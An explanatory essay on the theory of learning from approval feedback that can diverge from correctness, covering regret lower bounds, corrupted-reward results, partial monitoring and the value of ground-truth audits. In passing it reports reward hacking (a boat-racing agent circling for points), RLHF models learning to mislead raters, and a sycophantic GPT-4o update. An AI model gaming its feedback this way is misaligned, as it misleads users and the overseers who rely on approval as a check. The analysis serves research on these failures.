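# Can learning from feedback alone recover the truth? Limits on regret, and what occasional ground-truth audits add

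## The learner, the feedback and the truth it stands for

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program chooses actions, receives a signal after each one, and changes its later choices to receive more of that signal. In chess, the signal (won or lost) is what the designers want. For a chatbot or a coding assistant, it is usually a substitute, such as a thumbs-up from a person or a pass from a script that runs a few tests, and the designers hope that the answers that earn approval are also correct. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models, relies on that hope. Developers fit a scoring model to people's ratings and then train the assistant to score well on it.

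Suppose a learner is judged on correctness but sees only approval. We can say fairly exactly how well it can do and how much occasional checks against the truth help, but we first need to define some terms.

### Choosing among K actions

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines, each with an unknown payout, and has to decide which levers to pull. William Thompson posed the problem in 1933 with medical trials in mind, where some patients get the worse drug while the doctor learns which is better.

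*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) sets out the standard version of the problem. In each of T rounds, the learner picks one of K actions and sees a reward between 0 and 1, drawn at random from that action's fixed distribution. It does not see the rewards the other actions would have given, so it has to spend some rounds on actions that look worse, or it may never find out that one of them is the best.

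In this textbook version, the learner is judged on the same number it sees. Here, those are separate quantities. The *true reward* is the quantity the designers want the learner to maximise, and the learner does not see it. The *feedback* is the signal the learner sees every round.

### Two styles, two worlds

Take an assistant that can answer questions in style A or style B. Style A might be confident and fluent, style B hedged and dry. In each round a question arrives, the assistant picks a style, and a rater approves the answer or does not. The true reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. There are two hypotheses about how often each style gives correct answers:

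| | Raters approve | Correct in world 1 | Correct in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style A | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| Style B | 60% | 50% | 90% |

An *environment* is one complete hypothesis about how actions produce true reward and how they produce feedback. Worlds 1 and 2 are environments that differ in which style is better, but the approval rates are 70% and 60% in both. Two environments are *indistinguishable* if every action has the same distribution of feedback in both. Worlds 1 and 2 are indistinguishable, so a learner that sees only approvals cannot do well in both.

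An *audit* reveals the true reward of one answer at a price c. In the example, an expert reads the answer and determines whether it is correct. Twenty audits in 1,000 rounds make an audit rate of 2%. A single audit gives some evidence about which world is the true one, but not enough to be certain. Answers in style A are correct 90% of the time in world 1 and 50% of the time in world 2, so a correct one favours world 1 by 1.8 to 1 and an incorrect one favours world 2 by 5 to 1.

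Nobody audits everything because audits are expensive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) write in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that expert evaluators without a time limit typically establish the true reward in language-model training, which makes that reward too expensive to use for training at scale. In practice, developers collect judgments from individual people working quickly.

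### Counting the loss

*Regret* is the true reward of always taking the best action, minus the true reward the learner collected. If μ(a) is the average true reward of action a, and aₜ is the action in round t, then

R(T) = T · max μ(a) − Σ μ(aₜ),

where the sum runs over all T rounds. In world 1, an assistant that uses style A for 1,000 rounds gives 900 correct answers on average. One that uses style B gives 500, so its regret is 400. The difference between the best action and another is the gap Δ, here 0.4, and each round in the wrong style costs exactly that much. Regret is *linear* when it grows in proportion to T (400 after 1,000 rounds, 4,000 after 10,000), which means that the average loss per round never goes away. A learner that is actually learning has regret that grows more slowly than T.

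Regret depends on the environment, which is unknown in advance, so theorists look at the worst case. Always using style A gives regret 0 in world 1 and 400 in world 2, so its worst case is 400. Tossing a coin every round gives 200 in both worlds, so its worst case is 200. *Minimax regret* is the smallest worst-case regret that any learner can guarantee over a class of environments. For the ordinary bandit, where the learner observes the true reward, *Kullback-Leibler Maillard Sampling for Multi-armed Bandits with Bounded Rewards* (2023) gives a minimax regret of order √(KT) for K actions and T rounds. With two actions, √(KT) is about 45 at 1,000 rounds and about 447 at 100,000 rounds. Up to a constant factor, the average loss per round therefore falls from about 4.5% to under 0.5%. This is the benchmark for a learner that receives only feedback.

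One more tool measures how fast observations tell two hypotheses apart. The *KL divergence* between two probability distributions p and q is

KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)],

summed over the possible outcomes x. As Slivkins explains, it is the average amount by which one observation moves the log-likelihood ratio towards p when p is true. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. (It is not symmetric, so it is not quite a distance.)

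For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time against one that lands heads 60% of the time, the formula gives 0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4), or about 0.022 per toss. Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to a log ratio of about 4.6, so reaching them takes a bit over 200 tosses on average. If world 1 is true, each audit of style A contributes 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37, so about 13 audits reach the same odds. An approval doesn't help tell world 1 from world 2, because the approval rates are identical in both and the divergence is therefore zero.

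### When actions change the state

In a bandit, the choice made in one round has no effect on the options in later rounds. In a *Markov decision process*, it can. The process has a set of states, and in each round the action determines both the reward and the probabilities of moving to each next state. For an assistant, the state could be the conversation so far, since a first answer changes what the user asks next. The learner looks for a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state, and regret compares total reward over whole sequences of rounds.

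Looking one step ahead is not enough here. Suppose one action earns 0.9 and leads to a state where the best reward is 0.2, while another earns 0.6 and leads to a state where the best reward is 0.8. The second action is better over two rounds, with a total reward of 1.4 rather than 1.1.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) extended this framework to feedback that can be wrong. It added a corruption function, which converts the true reward in each state into the reward the learner observes, and measured regret on the true reward. Its running example is a program that Amodei and Clark trained on a boat-racing game in 2016. The program found a small lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly for a high score, and it lost every race. In most of the game, the score matched the designers' intention. Having multiple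 states makes this kind of failure worse, because a learner can move to the few states where the observed and true rewards differ and stay there.

### Noise, bias, and whether the feedback can reveal the bias

People often say that human feedback is "noisy", and the word covers several different problems. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, write a rater's signal as a sum:

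feedback = true reward + systematic bias + noise.

Noise is the part of the error in feedback that averages to zero. One rater is tired, another misreads a question, and over many ratings these slips cancel. If noise were the only problem, collecting enough ratings would solve it. With 100 ratings per style, the measured 10-point difference in approval between A and B has a standard error of nearly 7 points, so it could easily be luck. With 10,000 ratings per style, the standard error is under 0.7 points. Four times the data halves the standard error, and the confidence bounds that Slivkins derives for bandits shrink at the same rate.

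Collecting more ratings does not average out bias. In world 1 the raters undervalue style A by 20 points and overvalue style B by 10. In world 2 they overvalue A by 20 and undervalue B by 30. A million more ratings would determine the 70% to several decimal places but would not reduce the 20-point error. Everitt and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that most reinforcement-learning methods allow for a noisy reward but that the problem becomes harder when the observed reward may be a biased estimate of the true one.

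Bias does not always do damage, because its size matters less than whether it differs enough between actions to change their order. The raters in world 1 badly misjudge both styles but still prefer the right one, so a learner that follows them ends up with the best action. In world 2, style B is really better by 40 points, but the biases together favour style A by 50, so the raters prefer A.

The learner cannot work out the bias from ratings alone, because for each style it observes only the sum of true reward and bias. An approval rate of 70% could mean a true reward of 90% and a bias of −20 points, or a true reward of 50% and a bias of +20 points. To tell these apart, the learner needs either an assumption about how raters err or audits.

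Hiring more raters helps only if their biases differ and cancel out, which is doubtful. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) summarises earlier findings that people overestimate how factual assertive answers are and prefer answers that agree with them. It also cites findings that automatic evaluators built to mimic human judgement favour longer answers. Human and model judges share several of these biases, so replacing people with a language model may cost less but produce much the same error.

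Approval and correctness have diverged in documented cases. Wen and colleagues found that after RLHF, time-limited raters approved a model's answers more often, by 9.4 percentage points in question answering with a general-purpose reward model and by 14.3 in programming, while correctness barely rose. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, citing the company's post, reported that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The experiment is better evidence because it measured approval and correctness on the same answers, though it used small models (about 7 billion parameters) that are now far behind the frontier. The GPT-4o episode involved a deployed product, but OpenAI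 described the model's manner and gave no figure for accuracy.

An *accepted error* is a wrong answer that the feedback source approves. In world 2, at least 20 of every 100 answers in style A must be accepted errors, because raters approve 70 and only 50 are correct.

### Finding the best action takes less than finding the reward function

To keep regret low, a learner needs to know which style is better, but not how good each one is. For example, world 3 could be one in which style A is correct 80% of the time and style B 40%, again with approval rates of 70% and 60%. Nobody can tell world 3 from world 1 by looking at ratings, but the learner doesn't need to tell them apart to choose a style, because always using style A gives zero regret in both.

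The best action is *identifiable* when any two indistinguishable environments in the assumed class have the same best action. It is identifiable if worlds 1 and 3 are the only candidates, even though the correctness rates remain unknown, but not if world 2 is added. A more realistic case is a pool of raters who are too lenient or too strict by some unknown amount, the same for both styles. Their ratings cannot show how often either style is correct, but the 10-point difference between the styles is still accurate, so A is the better choice.

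Once the learner can see true rewards, finding the best style also takes far fewer observations than measuring how correct each style is. Slivkins treats "best-arm identification", where only the final guess counts, as a separate goal, and the number of samples it needs grows like 1/Δ². For a gap of 0.4 that is about 6, before constants and logarithms. Estimating each style's correctness to within one percentage point takes on the order of 1/0.01², or 10,000 samples per style. Good bandit algorithms exploit this difference. Successive Elimination, a standard one, drops an action as soon as its plausible range of rewards lies wholly below that of another, so it finishes with only a rough estimate of how bad the bad actions are. When every look at the truth costs c, stopping early saves c for each look avoided, which can add up to a large amount.

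In a Markov decision process, feedback must do more than rank individual rewards correctly, because the learner adds them up. Suppose one path earns true rewards of 0.5 and 0.5, and another earns 0.9 and 0. The first path is better, by 1.0 to 0.9. If a rater reports the square of the true reward at each step, the individual rewards stay in the right order, but the totals become 0.5 and 0.81, so a learner that maximises the reported total takes the wrong path.

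## Why identical feedback forces regret that grows with time

Worlds 1 and 2 have the same approval rates but different best styles, so a learner that sees only approvals cannot keep its regret low in both. The proof covers every such learner because it does not depend on how the learner chooses.

### The two-world argument

A learner here is any rule that turns its past actions and the feedback on them into probabilities for the next action. It can be a one-line formula or a large neural network. We run the same learner in both worlds.

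1. Before round 1 the record is empty, so the learner picks style A with the same probability in both worlds.
2. Whichever style it picks, the chance of approval is the same in both worlds. Each possible record after round 1 therefore has the same probability in world 1 as in world 2.
3. The choice in round 2 depends only on the record, so the same reasoning applies to round 2, and to every round after it.

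The learner therefore uses style A equally often, on average, in the two worlds. Call that average number of rounds n. In world 1, each of the T − n rounds in style B costs Δ. In world 2, each of the n rounds in style A costs Δ. Writing R₁ and R₂ for the expected regrets in the two worlds,

R₁ + R₂ = Δ(T − n) + Δn = ΔT.

The learner's regrets in the two worlds add up to ΔT, so at least one of them is ΔT/2 or more. The gap Δ does not shrink over time, so this regret grows linearly with T.

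With Δ = 0.4 and T = 1,000, the two regrets always add up to 400, and the learner can only move regret from one world to the other:

| Learner | Rounds in style A | Regret in world 1 | Regret in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses the style raters prefer | 1,000 | 0 | 400 |
| Tries style B for 100 rounds, then stays with A | 900 | 40 | 360 |
| Tosses a fair coin every round | 500 | 200 | 200 |
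| Always uses the style raters like less | 0 | 400 | 0 |

The learner that flips a coin ignores its feedback, yet no learner has a lower worst-case regret. It matches the lower bound exactly, so the minimax regret for this pair of worlds is 200 after 1,000 rounds and 2,000 after 10,000.

A fair coin is the right hedge only because the gap is the same in both worlds. If style B were 10 points better in world 2, while A stayed 40 points better in world 1, the best hedge would be to use A in 80% of rounds, which gives a regret of 80 per 1,000 rounds in either world. In general, with gaps Δ₁ and Δ₂, the best hedge has a regret of Δ₁Δ₂/(Δ₁ + Δ₂) per round. This is smaller than either gap but still a fixed amount per round.

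The argument works only if the whole record, including any side information, has the same distribution in both worlds. If raters also left comments and complained about factual errors more often in one world, those comments would distinguish the worlds even if approval rates were identical.

### Feedback that is almost identical

Two realistic hypotheses will rarely predict exactly the same approval rates. Suppose raters approve style A 70% of the time in world 1 but 71% in world 2, and everything else stays as it was. The records now have slightly different distributions, so the learner may behave differently in the two worlds. The KL divergence between these distributions bounds how much its behavior can differ.

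Lattimore and Szepesvari, in *Bandit Algorithms*, a standard textbook, first show that the divergence adds up over rounds. The probability of a complete record is a product with two factors per round: the probability that the learner picks this action given the past, and the probability of this feedback given the action. The learner follows the same rule in both worlds, so its own factors cancel when we divide the probability of a record in world 1 by its probability in world 2. Only the feedback factors remain. Taking logarithms and averaging over records in world 1 gives

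KL = Σ E₁[N(a)] · KL(a),

where the sum runs over the actions, E₁[N(a)] is the average number of times the learner takes action a in world 1, and KL(a) is the divergence between the two feedback distributions for that action. (An audit would add its own term to this sum.) For style A, the divergence between 70% and 71% is about 0.00024. For style B it is zero. Over T rounds, the total is therefore at most 0.00024 · T.

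The next step is the *Bretagnolle–Huber inequality*, which converts a divergence into a minimum chance of error. Let E be any event that we can check from the record. Then

P₁(E) + P₂(not E) ≥ ½ exp(−KL),

where P₁ and P₂ are probabilities in worlds 1 and 2. Think of E as "the record makes us guess world 2". The left side is then the chance of a wrong guess in world 1 plus the chance of a wrong guess in world 2. If the divergence is small, no way of guessing makes both chances small.

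Let p and q be the probabilities of a given record in the two worlds. The sum of the two error chances is at least the overlap of the distributions, Σ min(p, q). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (Σ √(pq))² is at most Σ min(p, q) times Σ max(p, q), and Σ max(p, q) is at most 2. By Jensen's inequality, (Σ √(pq))² is also at least exp(−KL). The overlap is therefore at least half of exp(−KL).

It remains to connect errors with regret. Chi (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, sets this out in lecture slides, and the steps for two styles are as follows. Let E be the event that the learner uses style A in at most half of the rounds. In world 1, E means at least T/2 rounds in the wrong style, so R₁ ≥ (ΔT/2) · P₁(E). In world 2, the wrong style is A, so R₂ ≥ (ΔT/2) · P₂(not E). Adding these and applying the inequality gives R₁ + R₂ ≥ (ΔT/4) · exp(−KL), and the larger regret is at least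 half the sum:

max(R₁, R₂) ≥ (ΔT/8) · exp(−KL).

Other bandit problems lead to the same expression. *On Penalization in Stochastic Multi-armed Bandits* (2022) derives it for learners that are penalized when they use an action in less than a required share of rounds. Its bound has an extra factor, 1 minus the sum of the required shares, which equals 1 when there are no requirements. *Toward the Optimal Regret-Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) uses the same two tools to show that the number of times a learner picks an action must vary by at least a certain amount.

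For the example with Δ = 0.4, the formula gives:

| Rounds T | Bound if approval rates are identical | KL if style A differs by one point (at most) | Bound if style A differs by one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.24 | 39 |
| 4,000 | 200 | 0.96 | 76 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 2.4 | 45 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 24 | almost 0 |

When the divergence per round is zero, the sum stays zero over any number of rounds, so the exponential factor is exactly 1 and the bound grows in proportion to T. With a one-point difference, the bound grows almost as fast at first, peaks at around 4,100 rounds and then falls. The regret itself does not fall, because a longer run includes all the losses of a shorter one. But after the peak the argument no longer proves any further loss, because the learner may by then have enough evidence to tell the worlds apart.

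A one-point difference is therefore enough, in principle, to avoid linear regret. It takes about 19,000 uses of style A, on average, to reach odds of 100 to 1 between approval rates of 70% and 71%. The learner also has to know that these are the only two possibilities. If the raters could be one point more lenient than expected for some unrelated reason, an approval rate of 71% would no longer indicate world 2.

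The same formula explains why regret grows only like √T in an ordinary bandit. There the feedback is the true reward, so a large gap between actions makes the two worlds easy to tell apart. In Lattimore and Szepesvari's construction, which uses normally distributed rewards with variance 1, the divergence is at most 2TΔ²/(K − 1). The gap that causes the most regret is therefore tiny, on the order of √(K/T), and the resulting bound is √((K − 1)T)/27. For two actions, the bound is about 1.2 after 1,000 rounds and 12 after 100,000. With identical approvals, a gap of 0.4 adds nothing to the divergence, and the exact bounds for the same numbers of rounds are 200 and 20,000.

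### Why the formula gives 50 when the true answer is 200

The Bretagnolle–Huber proof loses a factor of 2 in two places, so with zero divergence it gives ΔT/8, a quarter of the exact argument's ΔT/2.

One loss comes from the inequality itself, which guarantees only that P₁(E) + P₂(not E) is at least ½. If the two worlds give identical records, the sum is exactly 1, because the learner either does or does not use style A in at most half of the rounds. Lattimore and Szepesvari explain that the slack arises because the proof replaces Σ max(p, q) with 2, although Σ max(p, q) equals 1 when p and q are the same.

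The other loss comes from the event E, which is a crude measure of regret because it depends only on whether the learner used style B in at least half of the rounds. If the learner uses B in all 1,000 rounds of world 1, its regret is 400, but the proof includes only 200 of it. If the learner uses B in 499 rounds, the proof includes none of its regret.

We can avoid both losses. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event. If this distance is d, the average number of rounds in style A can differ between the worlds by at most dT, so R₁ + R₂ ≥ ΔT(1 − d). Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, goes back to the original form of Bretagnolle and Huber's result, which is d ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL)). Together these give

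max(R₁, R₂) ≥ (ΔT/2) · (1 − √(1 − exp(−KL))).

At zero divergence this is exactly ΔT/2. For the one-point difference and 1,000 rounds, it gives 107 instead of 39.

Pinsker's inequality, d ≤ √(KL/2), is better known and even sharper for small divergences, and would give about 131 here. But total variation distance never exceeds 1, so Pinsker's inequality is useless once the divergence exceeds 2, which can happen after about 8,300 rounds in this example. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound remains informative for any finite divergence.

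Canonne sees no clear advantage in the looser version with the ½ in front, but Lattimore and Szepesvari find the sharper version cumbersome and know of no application where it is crucial. The constant doesn't matter much for whether regret is linear. When the feedback is exactly identical, the direct argument is simpler and stronger.

### The no-free-lunch theorem for corrupted rewards

The two-world argument compares two hypotheses about a choice between styles. Everitt and colleagues prove a related result for Markov decision processes in which a corruption function can distort the observed reward. Rewards take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1.

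Suppose the learner cannot rule out any true reward function or any corruption function. By the theorem, every learner's worst-case regret is then at least half that of the worst possible learner, for any starting state and any number of rounds. Better design can therefore reduce worst-case regret by at most a factor of 2.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror world. If the true reward in a state is r, the mirror world has 1 − r there, and its corruption function changes to keep the observed reward the same. The rules for moving between states also stay the same, so the learner's record has the same distribution in both worlds.

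Let G be the total true reward that the learner collects in the original world over T rounds. In the mirror world it collects T − G. Let M be the highest total that any policy could collect in the original world and m the lowest. The policy that was worst in the original is best in the mirror, where it collects T − m. The two regrets therefore add up to

(M − G) + ((T − m) − (T − G)) = M − m.

This is the regret of the worst policy in the original world, and the learner incurs at least half of it in one of the two worlds. Choosing the original world with the largest M − m completes the proof.

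In the mirror image of world 1, style A is correct 10% of the time and style B 50%, while raters still approve 70% of A's answers and 60% of B's. The best style earns 400 more than the worst in both worlds, so every learner loses at least 200 in one of them. Pairing world 1 with world 2 also forces regret that grows with time, even though world 2 is not an exact mirror image, because the two-world argument needs only two worlds with the same feedback and different best actions.

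Everitt and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives the maximum reading. If the robot stays in the shower, it does badly in the world where that reading is false. If it bakes cakes instead, it does badly in the world where the cake reward is false and the shower reward is real. A designer can tell which world is real because the designer knows things about showers and cakes that are not in the robot's record.

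I think the theorem's proof is more useful than its statement, because the proof uses only one world and its mirror image. The theorem assumes a class with every possible corruption function, including raters who systematically prefer wrong answers. One could object that this assumes too much, and Everitt and colleagues themselves call the result unsurprising, because in such a class the observed reward has effectively no connection to the true one.

 
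Removing most of the class would not help as long as that pair stayed in it.

### Learners that follow the feedback

Unlike the two-world bound, Ghasemi and Crowley's Proposition 1 concerns a single world, such as World 2, in which the action with the highest average feedback is not the truly best one. They prove that in such a world, any learner whose regret *measured on the feedback* grows more slowly than T has linear regret on the true reward. In their version, true regret is at least ΔT minus a term of order √(T ln T).

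In world 2, raters approve A 10 percentage points more often than B, so each round in style B adds 0.1 to approval regret, while each round in style A adds 0.4 to true regret. A learner that earns more approval therefore comes closer to the maximum true regret. Suppose its approval regret is 447 after 100,000 rounds, which is the √(KT) benchmark with a constant of 1. It used style B at most 4,470 times and style A at least 95,530 times, so its true regret is at least about 38,200 out of a possible 40,000. After 1,000 rounds, the same benchmark gives an approval regret of about 45, which allows up to 450 rounds in style B, so the true regret is at least 220.

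The full proof assumes that feedback regret is at most of order √(T ln T), that a single action has the highest average feedback, and that its lead over the others is fixed. These assumptions are reasonable for standard bandit algorithms. If feedback regret is merely sublinear, the conclusion still holds, but the term subtracted from ΔT may be larger.

Proposition 1 identifies the world in which the learner fails, but it applies only to learners that do well on the feedback. A learner that always uses style B has zero true regret in world 2 but loses 100 approvals per 1,000 rounds, so the proposition does not cover it. The two-world bound applies to every learner, including this one, which loses 400 in world 1, but it does not identify the world in which a given learner will fail.

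Ghasemi and Crowley sometimes claim more than the proposition supports. For example, they conclude that standard reinforcement learners are mathematically guaranteed to fail once bias becomes systematic, but the biased raters in world 1 still lead the learner to the right style.

They also simulate a case in which every evaluator is biased, and cite Proposition 1 for the claim that recovering the best policy is impossible without external ground truth. Bias alone does not make recovery impossible, because a learner that knew all the evaluators preferred the worse action could do the opposite. Showing that recovery is impossible requires the two-world argument, which adds a second world where honest evaluators would give the same feedback.

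### How far the bound reaches

The bound describes the worst case and doesn't give the probability that it is real. If world 1 is the true world, following approval adds no regret. Lattimore and Szepesvari warn that worst-case bounds are often excessively conservative. They discuss a learner that always picks the same action, which has zero regret where that action is best and linear regret elsewhere. In an ordinary bandit this is a poor strategy, because other learners have low regret everywhere. No learner does when the feedback is identical, so a designer has to choose the world in which the learner will do badly.

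A learner can start with a prior over the worlds. If past experience with similar raters makes world 1 80% likely, always using style A is the best bet, with an expected regret of 0.2 × 400 = 80 per 1,000 rounds. At 99%, the expected regret is 4. These losses may be acceptable, but the learner never improves on them, because each approval is as likely in one world as in the other. A learner that starts at 80% is still at 80% after a million ratings. All its information about which style is better comes from the prior, so feedback cannot correct the prior if it is wrong.

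Everitt and colleagues show that a learner can do badly even when nearly all its feedback is accurate. Their learner has a prior over possible worlds and maximises expected *true* reward, treating the observed reward only as evidence. At most two states have false rewards, the learner can reach any state and stay there, and high rewards are common. After exploring, the learner settles in the state that looks best under its prior. But another world that satisfies the same assumptions would produce the same observations, and in that world the chosen state has the lowest true reward and the state that looked worst has the highest. With ten states of uncertain reliability, the average regret per round approaches 0.9 in that world. Moving among those states at random would keep it at or below 0.5, because the assumption that high rewards are common guarantees an average true reward of at least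 0.5 across them.

Some pairs of worlds force no regret, such as worlds 1 and 3, where style A is best in both. The regret a pair forces depends on how much the learner must lose by choosing the same action in both worlds. If the best actions differ but the gap is only 0.01, the regret bound is 5 per 1,000 rounds.

A good compromise between the two styles also lowers the worst-case regret. Suppose a style C is correct 85% of the time in both worlds and has the same approval rate in each. Always using C loses 5 percentage points of accuracy per round in either world, so the worst-case regret over 1,000 rounds drops from 200 to 50. With more than two actions, the Δ in the bound is the smallest total per-round loss of any action across the two worlds. Here Δ is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1, so ΔT/2 is also 50.

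More computing power does not change the bound, because the proof already allows the learner to follow any rule. There is an exception when the correct answer follows from the question, as in arithmetic. A sufficiently capable system could work out that style A gives wrong sums, and so rule out world 1. The bound would then no longer apply, because the system would have excluded one of the worlds using knowledge about correctness that it did not get from the feedback.

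Exploration does not help either if every action gets the same feedback in both worlds. It changes how often the learner takes each action, but each use adds zero to the total divergence. Exploration can help if even one action, possibly a bad one, gets different feedback in the two worlds. Suppose answers in a style D are always wrong, but raters approve 60% of them in world 1 and 40% in world 2. Each use of D adds about 0.08 to the divergence, so about 57 uses give odds of 100 to 1 on average. The learner loses about 51 in correctness over those rounds. It can then choose between A and B with only a small chance of error, although it has never seen a true reward.

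## Which kinds of feedback permit learning: the four classes of partial monitoring

Feedback that is identical in two worlds forces linear regret, but one informative action, even a bad one such as style D, can be enough to avoid it. *Partial monitoring* is the general theory of learning from a signal that is not the loss. It shows that for every problem with finitely many actions and outcomes, the minimax regret is either zero or grows like √T, T^(2/3) or T.

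### Losses and signals in two tables

In each round, the world produces one *outcome* from a finite list, and the learner picks an action without seeing the outcome. The *loss matrix* gives the loss for each action (row) and outcome (column). The *feedback matrix* has the same layout, but its entries are the signals that the learner sees. The learner knows both matrices in advance, but during play it sees only the signal, not the outcome or the loss.

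In a simpler version of the two styles, exactly one of them gives a correct answer to each question. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, so it equals 1 minus the true reward.

| | Loss if A is correct | Loss if B is correct | Signal if A is correct | Signal if B is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style A | 0 | 1 | blank | blank |
| Style B | 1 | 0 | blank | blank |

The blank stands for feedback that does not depend on which style is correct. An environment is now a single number p, the share of questions on which style A is correct.

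Random approvals fit the same scheme if each outcome is expanded to specify, for both styles, whether the answer is correct and whether the rater would approve it. These four yes-or-no facts give 16 possible outcomes, and worlds 1 and 2 are probability distributions over them.

### Cells and neighbours

The *cell* of an action is the set of outcome distributions for which that action is best. Style A has an expected loss of 1 − p and style B has one of p, so A's cell is every p from 1/2 to 1 and B's is every p from 0 to 1/2. An action whose cell is empty is never best.

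Two actions are *neighbours* if their cells share a border. With two outcomes, the border is a single point, here p = 1/2. With three outcomes, the possible distributions fill a triangle and the cells divide it into polygons. Neighbours then share a side, and touching at a corner is not enough. (In general, the border has one dimension less than the cells.)

A learner only needs to compare neighbouring actions to eliminate those that aren't the best. Bartók, Zolghadr and Szepesvári (2012) point out in *An adaptive algorithm for finite stochastic partial monitoring* that every such action has a neighbour with a lower expected loss.

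### Global and local observability

A game is *globally observable* if the signals of all actions together reveal the difference in loss between any two actions. Formally, for every pair of actions a and b there must be weights w such that

L(a, o) − L(b, o) = Σ w(c, Φ(c, o)) for every outcome o,

where the sum runs over all actions c, and Φ(c, o) is the signal that action c gives under outcome o. The learner can then estimate the difference by counting how often each action produces each signal and applying the weights.

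The condition concerns differences in loss because a learner can find the best action without ever knowing its own loss. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) gives an example with outcomes numbered 1 to 4. The first action has losses 1, ½, ½ and 0, the second has ½, 1, 0 and ½, and either action reveals only whether the outcome was odd or even. After an odd outcome, the first action's loss could be 1 or ½, but either way it is ½ more than the second's. After an even outcome, it is ½ less.

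A game is *locally observable* if the learner can compare any two neighbours using only their own signals and those of any action that is as good as they are everywhere on their common border. Two of the cases below depend on these extra actions.

The *signal matrix* of an action has a row for each signal and a column for each outcome, with a 1 where that outcome produces that signal and a 0 elsewhere. Multiplying it by the outcome distribution q gives the distribution of signals. Global observability means that every row of loss differences is a weighted sum of rows from these matrices. If this fails for two neighbours, then by linear algebra there is a direction in which changing q changes their loss difference but not the distribution of any signal. Moving q slightly each way along that direction from the border between them gives two indistinguishable environments with different best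 actions.

The game with blank signals fails the test because the loss difference between A and B is −1 in one column and +1 in the other, while any weighted sum of blanks is the same in both. The 16-outcome version with approvals also fails. Two outcomes can have the same approvals but different correct answers, so no weights on approvals can match the loss difference in both.

### The classification theorem

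| Class | Condition | Minimax regret | At 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is best for every outcome distribution | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | Locally observable, but not trivial | √T | 100 |
| Hard | Globally but not locally observable | T^(2/3) | 464 |
| Hopeless | Not globally observable | T | 10,000 |

In a trivial game, one action is always best, so the learner has nothing to learn. In a hopeless game, the two-world argument applies to the pair of environments just described, so regret grows linearly.

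Bartók and colleagues explain the √T regret of easy games roughly as follows. Suppose an action is worse than its best neighbour by δ. The learner can compare the two by playing only them, which takes about 1/δ² rounds, as in an ordinary bandit. Each round adds at most δ to the regret, so the comparison adds about 1/δ in total. Playing the worse action throughout would add δT. The regret from this action is therefore at most the smaller of 1/δ and δT, which is never more than √T. Over 10,000 rounds, a gap of 0.01 gives a regret of about 100, while gaps of 0.1 and 0.001 each give about 10.

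In a hard game, the signals that separate two neighbouring actions come from some other action that is worse than both by a fixed amount, so exploring adds substantial regret even when the gap between the neighbours is small. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove the lower bound by taking two environments slightly to either side of the border where the neighbours are equally good. Every action that is as good as the neighbours on that border gives the same signals in both environments, so the learner must either play a worse action or risk choosing the wrong neighbour. Balancing the regret from these two options gives a lower bound of order T^(2/3).

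Bartók and colleagues note that an algorithm that explores until it has eliminated one of two neighbouring actions would have linear regret on the border, where both are exactly equally good. It would never eliminate either, so it would keep gathering information it doesn't need through actions that add regret. Their algorithm therefore limits the use of such actions to about T^(2/3) rounds.

Several groups proved the theorem in stages over almost two decades. In 2001 Piccolboni and Schindelhauer showed that a finite game has regret of at most about T^(3/4) if it is globally observable, and linear regret otherwise. In 2006 Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz showed that the same algorithm achieves T^(2/3). They also found a game in which no learner can do better, and asked which games allow a faster rate. In *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011), Antos, Bartók and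 colleagues answered this for nearly all games with two outcomes.

Also in 2011, Bartók, Pál and Szepesvári introduced local observability and extended the four classes to games with any finite number of outcomes, drawn at random. Foster and Rakhlin then covered outcomes that an adversary fixes in advance. A 2014 paper by Bartók, Foster and others left open only games with certain actions that are never the only best choice. Lattimore and Szepesvári completed the classification in 2018 by classifying these games. Their 2019 paper, *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*, removed a logarithmic factor from the upper bound for easy games.

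### Adding an audit to the answer

In the theory, an audit is another action. In the two-style game, suppose the learner can answer in either style and also audit, which reveals the correct style but adds a loss of c. Loss is measured in wrong answers, so at c = 0.1 ten audits add as much loss as one mistake. Regret now includes the loss from audits.

| | Loss if A is correct | Loss if B is correct | Signal |
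|---|---|---|---|
| Style A | 0 | 1 | blank |
| Style B | 1 | 0 | blank |
| Style A with audit | c | 1 + c | which style was correct |
| Style B with audit | 1 + c | c | which style was correct |

If c is above 0, an audited answer is always worse than the same answer without the audit, so both audited actions have empty cells. A and B are still neighbours, with their border at p = 1/2.

The game is now globally observable. Suppose the signal "A was correct" has a weight of −1 when it comes from the third action, "B was correct" has a weight of +1, and everything else has a weight of 0. The weighted sum is then −1 in the first column and +1 in the second, which is exactly the difference in loss between A and B. But the game is not locally observable, because A and B themselves produce only blanks. The minimax regret is therefore of order T^(2/3), so adding the third action moves the game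 from the hopeless class to the hard class.

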